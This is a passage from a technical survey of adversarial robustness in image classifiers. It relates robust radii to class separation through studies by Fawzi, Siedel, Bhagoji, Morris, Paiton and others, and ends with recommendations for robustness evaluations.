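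Bartoldson and colleagues attribute both this plateau and their estimate of 90.46% for people to invalid images. The two figures could agree by coincidence. The estimate for people depends on which images fooled one network, and attacks on a better network would produce different images. The plateau is extrapolated from one family of networks and one training method, so E may include failings of that method as well as limits in the data. No known lower bound on the optimal robust error comes near 10% for CIFAR-10 at this budget, although a low bound computed from samples is weak evidence that the optimal error is low.

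### Altering the images but not their meaning

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding and colleagues (2019) tested whether changing the separation between classes changes how robust a trained network becomes. They blurred MNIST digits slightly and increased the contrast of CIFAR-10 images by pushing pixel values toward 0 and 1. People can still recognise the altered images, and the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks stayed about the same, but their robust accuracy fell with the blurring and rose with the contrast. Robust accuracy was correlated with the distance between classes, but that distance did not fully account for the changes.

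The extreme case of the contrast experiment shows how separation can help. If every pixel value is exactly 0 or 1, any two different images are 1 apart in the l-infinity norm. A classifier that starts by rounding each pixel value will undo every perturbation smaller than 0.5, so its robust accuracy against these perturbations equals its clean accuracy.

The same case shows why separation is a poor predictor of robustness. The l-infinity distance between two images is 1 whether they differ in one pixel or a thousand, so an easy dataset and a hard one can have the same separation. A network without the rounding step, trained on the same data, may learn to add up small changes across many pixels, which is what makes linear classifiers fragile.

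### Separation in feature space

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer is usually a linear classifier of those features. Training pushes the classes apart in feature space, sometimes by explicit design, as in the networks of Pang and colleagues. But classes that are far apart in feature space can still be close together in input space. If the features have Lipschitz constant L, classes D apart in feature space must be at least D/L apart in input space. With D = 10 and L = 1,000, the guaranteed input distance is only 0.01.

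The actual input distance can be much larger, but the classifier can still be fragile. Suppose two inputs of different classes are 2 apart and their features are 10 apart. If the features changed at a constant rate along the line between the inputs, the rate would be 5, and a boundary halfway between the features would be 1 from each input. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, the whole change could instead occur within 0.01 of one input. The classes are equally far apart in both cases, in input space and in feature space, but the second network may have a robust radius a hundred times smaller.

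Training that only increases the distance between features may not make a classifier more robust, because scaling up the features increases that distance without changing any robust radius. The useful quantity is the distance between features relative to how fast they can change with the input, as in the bound m/(2L) derived from the existence theorem.

CLIP, a widely used model that gives photographs and matching captions similar features, is an extreme example. Salvatore and colleagues report that the features of a cat photograph typically have a similarity of about 0.3 to those of a short caption such as "an image of a cat", on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. White noise scores about 0.25. By adjusting noise, they produced images that still looked like noise but scored above 0.6 with captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", higher than real photographs normally score with their captions.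 Scores were just as high with a caption of random letters.

The resolution study provides a more direct test, because one of its four designs puts a small trainable network on top of CLIP's fixed features. On Food-30 at 64 × 64, adversarial training multiplied the mean squared change needed to fool ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, by 23, but multiplied it by only 1.6 for the design with fixed features. Adversarial training of the top layers can move the decision boundary within feature space, but it cannot reduce how far a small change in the pixels moves the features. Putting a denoiser in front of CLIP does change how pixels map to features, and it raised the necessary change by a factor of 15, though some of that increase may only be because the attack worked less well against the denoiser.

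## Judging a decision boundary against class separation

A robust radius of 0.3 is about the best one can expect for an image whose nearest neighbour in another class is 0.6 away. If that neighbour is at least 20 away, the same radius means that the decision boundary is needlessly close to the image. Judging a boundary by its robust radius therefore requires knowing the distance between the classes. Clean accuracy does not show whether a boundary is too close, because any boundary that passes between two classes separates them perfectly, whether it lies midway between them or almost touches one.

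Researchers have judged classifiers against the distance to the other class, the accuracy possible under noise of size r, and the optimal robust error. The same classifiers can rank differently depending on which benchmark is used.

### The distance to the nearest image of another class

Fawzi and colleagues compare a classifier's average robustness with the nearest-class distance, which is the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class. They call a classifier "not robust" if its average robustness is far below this distance.

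Expecting a decision boundary to be as far from each point as the nearest point of another class is too strict by about a factor of two. Two correctly classified points of different classes can't both be more than half the distance between them from the boundary, so half the nearest-class distance is a fairer target. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, always reaches this target on the training points. A classifier that falls well short of it has a worse-placed boundary than that simple rule.

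But half the distance is not a strict upper limit. In the earlier example with points at 0, 1, 10 and 30, half the average nearest-class distance is 3.875, but moving two of the nearest-neighbour boundaries raises the average robustness to 5.25.

Fawzi and colleagues tested five SVMs on their two image tasks, MNIST 4s against 5s and CIFAR-10 airplanes against automobiles. The polynomial SVMs use products of two or three pixels. In the RBF SVMs, a training example's influence fades with distance, quickly in the narrow version and slowly in the wide one. The nearest-class distance was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs, so the fairer targets are half those distances, 0.36 and 0.195.

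| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: average robustness | Share of 0.36 | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average robustness | Share of 0.195 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 22% | 21.3% | 0.04 | 21% |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 53% | 15.3% | 0.03 | 15% |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 67% | 15.0% | 0.04 | 21% |
| Wide RBF | 1.1% | 0.16 | 44% | 16.0% | 0.04 | 21% |
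| Narrow RBF | 0.5% | 0.32 | 89% | 13.1% | 0.06 | 31% |

On the digits, the cubic and narrow RBF classifiers have almost the same accuracy, differing by one error in 1,000 test images, but one uses two-thirds of the target distance and the other nearly nine-tenths.

The linear SVM's low share has two causes. Half the distance between the class means is 0.14 for these digits, so even the best error-free linear classifier could reach only 39% of the target. The SVM achieved 0.08. Most of its shortfall therefore comes from the flat boundary and the rest from where training placed it. (This split is approximate, because the SVM misclassified 4.8% of its training images.)

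On the photographs, none of the classifiers achieved even a third of the robustness that the separation between classes allows. Fawzi and colleagues suggest using more flexible classifiers or better training. The width of the kernel may also matter, because the "narrow" kernel was much wider relative to the distance between classes on the photographs than on the digits. Its width of about 0.32 is less than half the nearest-class distance for digits but most of that distance for photographs.

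The robustness figures behind these shares are upper bounds because they come from an attack. Fawzi and colleagues also measured both quantities on training images, where the nearest-neighbour rule gets the highest possible share even if it classifies new images badly. A high share is therefore impressive only if the test error is also low.

Dividing one average by another can also hide a badly placed boundary. In the four-point example, suppose the boundary between 0 and 1 moves from 0.5 to 0.01. The robust radii at these two points, both initially 0.5, become 0.01 and 0.99, so the average does not change. The classifier still reaches 100% of the target, although the robust radius at 0 is only 2% of that point's half-distance. Computing the share separately for each point would reveal the bad placement.

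### Noise as large as half the class separation

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers*, use the class separation to set the size of random noise in a test. Their interest is machinery safety, where a risk assessment needs the probability that a component will fail. They regard deliberate attacks as mainly a security concern. Other tests of this kind choose the noise from knowledge of the application, such as how much a camera's images vary, but theirs requires only a labelled dataset:

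1. Find the smallest distance between two differently labelled points and halve it to get r.
2. Measure the classifier's clean accuracy on the test set.
3. Replace each test point with one or more random points drawn uniformly from the ball of radius r around it, and measure the accuracy again.
4. Divide the change in accuracy by the clean accuracy.

The result is the minimal separation corruption robustness, or MSCR:

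MSCR = (accuracy under noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

By the existence theorem, some classifier could classify every noisy point correctly, so Siedel and colleagues interpret a negative score as a theoretically avoidable loss of accuracy. A score of −10% means that the classifier gives a tenth fewer correct answers when noise is added.

On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106 (27/255) in the l-infinity norm. Siedel and colleagues trained the same kind of network with different amounts of random noise in its training images and averaged the results over 20 runs.

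| Noise in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise of size r | MSCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% | −26.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 (r) | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

Accuracy on clean images and accuracy on noisy images are more informative than the MSCR, the ratio that combines them. The MSCR rises steadily with the training noise, as a measure of noise robustness should, but the least accurate network has the highest score. On both clean and noisy images, the network trained with noise of 0.07 is more accurate than the one trained with 0.15, yet it has a lower MSCR. A constant classifier scores exactly zero because noise never changes its answers, and a perfect classifier also scores zero.

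A positive score means that noise corrected more answers than it spoiled. Siedel and colleagues attribute this to misclassified points tending to lie close to the boundary, where noise can easily push them to the correct side, while a robust network's correct points lie farther away. A positive score could also arise because training on noisy images includes almost no clean ones, since nearly all random noise with the same limit has about the same overall strength in 3,072 dimensions. Consistent with this, the network trained with noise of 0.15 was most accurate at that noise level (85.4%) and least accurate on clean images.

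#### Why r is not a threshold for random noise

Siedel and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in accuracy as noise passed r and found none. Such a drop might be expected if r were the limit of what classifiers can withstand. The ordinary network's accuracy had already fallen to 84.1% at noise of 0.05 and 76.7% at 0.07, and fell further to 37.5% at 0.15. The network trained with noise of size r was 86.1% accurate both on clean images and under noise of 0.15, which is 1.4 times r.

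When random noise exceeds r, the balls around the closest pair of images begin to overlap, but the noise almost never lands in the overlap, so r has no special role here. Suppose the two images differ by 0.05 on average in each of their 3,072 values. With noise of up to 0.15, the share of one image's ball that lies inside the other's is the product of 3,072 factors, one for each value, and is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰. A loss of accuracy at 0.15 would therefore be just as avoidable as a loss at r. But an attacker can choose a point in the overlap, so r is a limit for worst-case perturbations.

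For the same reason, a good MSCR is weak evidence that a network resists attacks. Suppose a network's boundary is flat near each CIFAR-10 image and lies at an l2 distance of 0.2. Noise of size r has a component toward the boundary with a standard deviation of r/√3 = 0.061, so it moves an image across the boundary only about 0.05% of the time. The network's MSCR would be almost perfect. But an attacker could change its prediction on every image with an l2 perturbation of 0.2, which is a typical change of 0.0036 per pixel value, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Among the digit classifiers, the quadratic SVM showed a similar gap. It tolerated random noise of length 2.15 but had an average robustness of 0.19.

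The score also depends on a minimum, because the single closest pair sets r. Adding data can only shrink r, which makes the test easier. On the raw SVHN dataset, r is zero and so is every classifier's score. The cleaned versions of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and MNIST would give noise levels of 0.047, 0.106 and 0.37, so scores from different datasets come from tests of very different difficulty. Siedel and colleagues intend the score for comparing classifiers on one dataset, where this is less of a problem.

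#### Choosing the training noise

Siedel and colleagues also used a dataset of 4,674 points in a unit square, with a random forest as the classifier. For this dataset, r is 0.004013, half the smallest distance of 0.008026. Zhao and colleagues, who supplied the data, say the same 0.004013 comes from the smallest distance itself. If it is half that distance, their cells leave a much wider margin for error than their description suggests.

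Training with noise of 0.007 cut the random forest's clean error from 0.47% to 0.22% and improved its accuracy at every noise level tested. That amount of training noise was 1.7 times r, above the level at which the theory guarantees that classes can stay apart. Siedel and colleagues suggest that most points were much farther from the other class than the closest pair of points were from each other. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy came from training noise of 0.01, less than a tenth of r, and the gain over ordinary training was not statistically significant. The class separation therefore did not predict the best amount of training noise on either dataset.

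Training noise did not help a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on the same points. With noise up to 0.007, its clean accuracy and MSCR stayed constant and above the random forest's. This is expected of a rule that already places its boundary halfway between the classes.

Siedel and colleagues take the random forest's improvement as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. The improvement shows this for random noise on that dataset, but it does not test the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, which arises under worst-case perturbations.

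### The excess over the optimal robust error

A classifier's robust error consists of the optimal robust error, which no boundary can avoid, and an excess that a better boundary could remove. The optimal transport calculation gives the optimal robust error for a sample of images, and subtracting it from the classifier's robust error gives the excess. This comparison uses the same worst-case attack for the classifier and the optimal one, and it accounts for all close pairs of images from different classes instead of just one pair.

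The earlier example on a line shows how the optimal robust error differs from the nearest-class distance. Class A has inputs at 0, 1 and 5, and class B has inputs at 1.5, 3 and 9. At a budget of 1, the optimal robust error is two in six.

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at e = 1 | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour, with boundaries at 1.25, 4 and 7 | 0 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| A below 7, B above | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0 |

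The nearest-neighbour classifier meets the first criterion, with an average robustness of 0.96 against a target of 0.875, but an attacker can defeat it at the points 1, 1.5, 3 and 5. The other classifier misclassifies 1.5 and 3, which lets it protect 1 and 5. Which is better depends on how often attacks happen. An excess over the target can therefore come from correct answers that an attacker can change, so it should be read alongside the clean error.

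Bhagoji and colleagues made this comparison for adversarially trained networks, using the same pairs of classes and the same l2 norm as in their calculation of the optimal robust error. They trained small three-layer networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which reached 99.9% clean accuracy, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, which reached 97%. They measured robust error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's loss while staying within the budget.

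The networks had more robust error than necessary on all three datasets. The excess grew with the budget and was largest on CIFAR-10. The networks' clean accuracy was near-perfect, so it did not reveal this excess.

Beyond a certain budget, adversarial training no longer converged to a useful classifier. The table also gives each budget as a typical change per pixel value, because CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as the others.

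| Dataset | Largest l2 budget at which training converged | Typical change per pixel value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3.8 | 0.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Bhagoji and colleagues believe that training fails because many attacked images lie close to the boundary at these budgets, which makes the task very hard. On CIFAR-10, a lack of room between the classes cannot be the main reason. CIFAR-10 has the most room of the three datasets in l2 distance, and its optimal robust error approaches one half only at a much larger budget than on the other two. Yet training fails at a much smaller budget, and the networks could use less of the available room than on the other datasets.

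The true excess is at least as large as the measured one. Bhagoji and colleagues evaluated the networks on the same images that they used to compute the optimum, so the optimum is exact for those images. The attack may have missed some successful perturbations, which would make the measured excess too small.

The comparison is less certain for new images. The optimal error on a sample tends to be lower than on the distribution it comes from, so part of a network's apparent excess error may be unavoidable. The sample's optimum is also achieved by a classifier that can fit each image individually, and a network that has to learn a general rule from the same images may not be able to match it.

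### Where a robust boundary should lie

The best position for a boundary depends on whether the classes overlap. Where they do, the most accurate boundary follows the points at which both labels are equally likely. Morris and colleagues determine how far the best boundary under attack can be from that one.

On a line, a simple balance fixes the position. Suppose a classifier assigns points below b to class A and points above b to class B, and suppose the classes are equally common. Moving b up slightly protects the A inputs that lie a distance e below it, because an attacker can no longer push them across. It also exposes the B inputs a distance e above it. At the best boundary these effects cancel, so

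density of A at b − e = density of B at b + e

With e = 0, this is the usual condition for the most accurate boundary. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with equal means, the best boundary at e = 0.5 is at 2.24, because the narrow class has the same density at 1.74 as the wide class has at 2.74, 0.088. This boundary is 0.67 from the most accurate one, which is more than the budget of 0.5.

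In higher dimensions, the balance also depends on curvature. A layer just inside a curved boundary has a different area from a layer just outside it, so the two densities no longer have to be equal.

Morris and colleagues limit the shift by looking for a change that would improve a boundary that had moved too far:

1. Suppose the region that the robust classifier assigns to class A extends a distance D into territory where class B is more likely. Choose the farthest point and reassign a ball of radius R around it to class B.
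2. The reassignment is beneficial inside the ball, because B inputs are more common there. Morris and colleagues assume that B's advantage grows at least in proportion to the distance from the most accurate boundary, so the benefit per unit of volume is at least proportional to D.
3. An attacker can now also reach the reassigned region from outside. This increases the volume in which A inputs may be exposed by a factor of up to (1 + 2e/R)^d, which is about 1 + 2de/R when e is small. The cost is therefore proportional to de/R.
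4. If the most accurate boundary may have corners, R has to shrink with D. With R = D/2, the benefit exceeds the cost when D is larger than a constant times √(de). The original classifier was then not the best under attack, so D cannot be that large.
5. If the most accurate boundary is smooth enough, R can stay fixed as D shrinks. The limit on D is then a constant times de.

For a fixed number of dimensions, these are the limits of order √e and e mentioned earlier. To halve the limit, the budget e must fall by a factor of four, or two in the smooth case, whatever the dimension. Morris and Murray's previous limit was of order e^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks as e falls when the dimension d is high.

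The constants still make the result uninformative for images. If all the other constants were 1, an l2 budget of 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions would allow a shift of √1536, or about 39, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube of all possible images.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers trained on finite samples. In the smooth case, it requires slightly more than e^(−2d) samples, ignoring constants. At e = 0.1, this is 10,000 samples in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵⁶⁸ in the 784 dimensions of MNIST.

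The theorem also assumes that inputs can occur everywhere, so it does not cover classes with a gap between them. Many boundaries through such a gap are equally accurate. If the gap is wider than 2e, every boundary in it that stays more than e from both classes also has zero robust error. A test at the single budget e then cannot distinguish a boundary in the middle of the gap from one just over e from one class.

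Choosing between boundaries requires a further preference. The halfway boundary guarantees the closest pair the largest possible radius. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work on a different preference, which is built into adversarial training. As the budget approaches zero, the training selects, from equally accurate classifiers, one whose boundary has the smallest perimeter. Such a boundary avoids unnecessary folds but need not run halfway between the classes.

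### Boundaries of trained networks near test images

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured where networks place their boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the same images, so the separation between classes is the same for both. Differences in distance to the boundary therefore reflect how much of that separation each network uses.

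Most attacks look for one nearby boundary point. Paiton and colleagues searched for the closest boundary point, then repeatedly searched for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier directions, until they had 50 directions. They also chose 100 random directions within the space spanned by the first few, and located the boundary along each by repeatedly halving an interval.

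Paiton and colleagues kept finding nearby boundary points with this procedure, and the distance increased slowly and smoothly with each additional direction. With a single flat boundary, the procedure would stop after one step, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest one runs parallel to the boundary. Nine flat boundaries, one for each other class, could supply at most nine directions if the search were exact. The perturbations were still not noticeable to the eye at the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but they became visible at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained network.

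Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close to an image across a large continuous subspace. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on narrow spikes in the boundary. It also means a defence cannot succeed by blocking only a few dangerous directions.

The sampled distances probably make the boundary look more uniformly close than it is. Paiton and colleagues counted a direction only if it reached the boundary before any pixel value left its allowed range. In some subspaces, as few as 40% of directions met this condition for the ordinary network, and as few as 60% for the adversarially trained one. In the remaining directions, the boundary may be much farther away, or absent among valid images. In some of their pictures of two-dimensional slices, the boundary also recedes sharply between two directions in which it is close.

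Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. Both distance and curvature varied far more with the training method than with the network's architecture or test accuracy. Similarly, the digit classifiers had nearly equal test errors, but their boundary distances were very different fractions of what the class separation allowed.

A flat boundary can still lie right next to an image, as the linear SVM's does, so flatness alone does not make a classifier robust. But it makes other measurements easier to interpret. Paiton and colleagues measured much less curvature in random subspaces than in those their attack found. Estimates that treat the boundary as flat are therefore more reliable for random noise than for an attacker who can search for the worst direction.

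The study also recorded which wrong classes lay near each image. Adversarial training increased their variety for eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. Around cat images, for example, the entropy of the nearby labels rose from 1.56 to 1.97, compared with 2.20 for an even spread over all nine wrong classes. An ordinary network's closest boundaries more often lead to a few particular classes. A test that targets only one wrong class per image could therefore misjudge the two kinds of network by different amounts.

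### What an evaluation should report

A robustness figure is comparable with the room between the classes only if the evaluation gives enough detail to place both on the same scale:

1. *The norm, the budget and the type of perturbation.* An l2 radius says nothing definite about an l-infinity separation. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish the question of whether any failing input exists within a region, which formal verification addresses, from the probability of meeting one, which statistical tests estimate.
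2. *The class separation and how the researchers computed it.* The report should name the norm, the number of images and any examples removed. The spread of distances to the nearest image of another class is more useful than the minimum alone.
3. *Clean accuracy next to every robustness score.* Without it, a constant classifier can look robust.
4. *The distribution of robust radii.* A curve of robust accuracy at many budgets shows how many points have a small radius. Dividing each radius by half that point's distance to the other class also shows whether a small radius is the classifier's fault or a result of where the point lies.
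5. *Whether the radii come from attacks or proofs.* A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robust radius and a proof gives a lower bound. If an attack changes the answer at 0.3 and a proof rules out any change below 0.1, the radius lies between the two.

An attack that misses the smallest perturbation makes a boundary appear to use a larger share of the room between classes than it does. A small sample of images makes the share look too small, because it overestimates the distance to the other class. These errors can partly cancel, so a plausible share is no evidence that either measurement is accurate.
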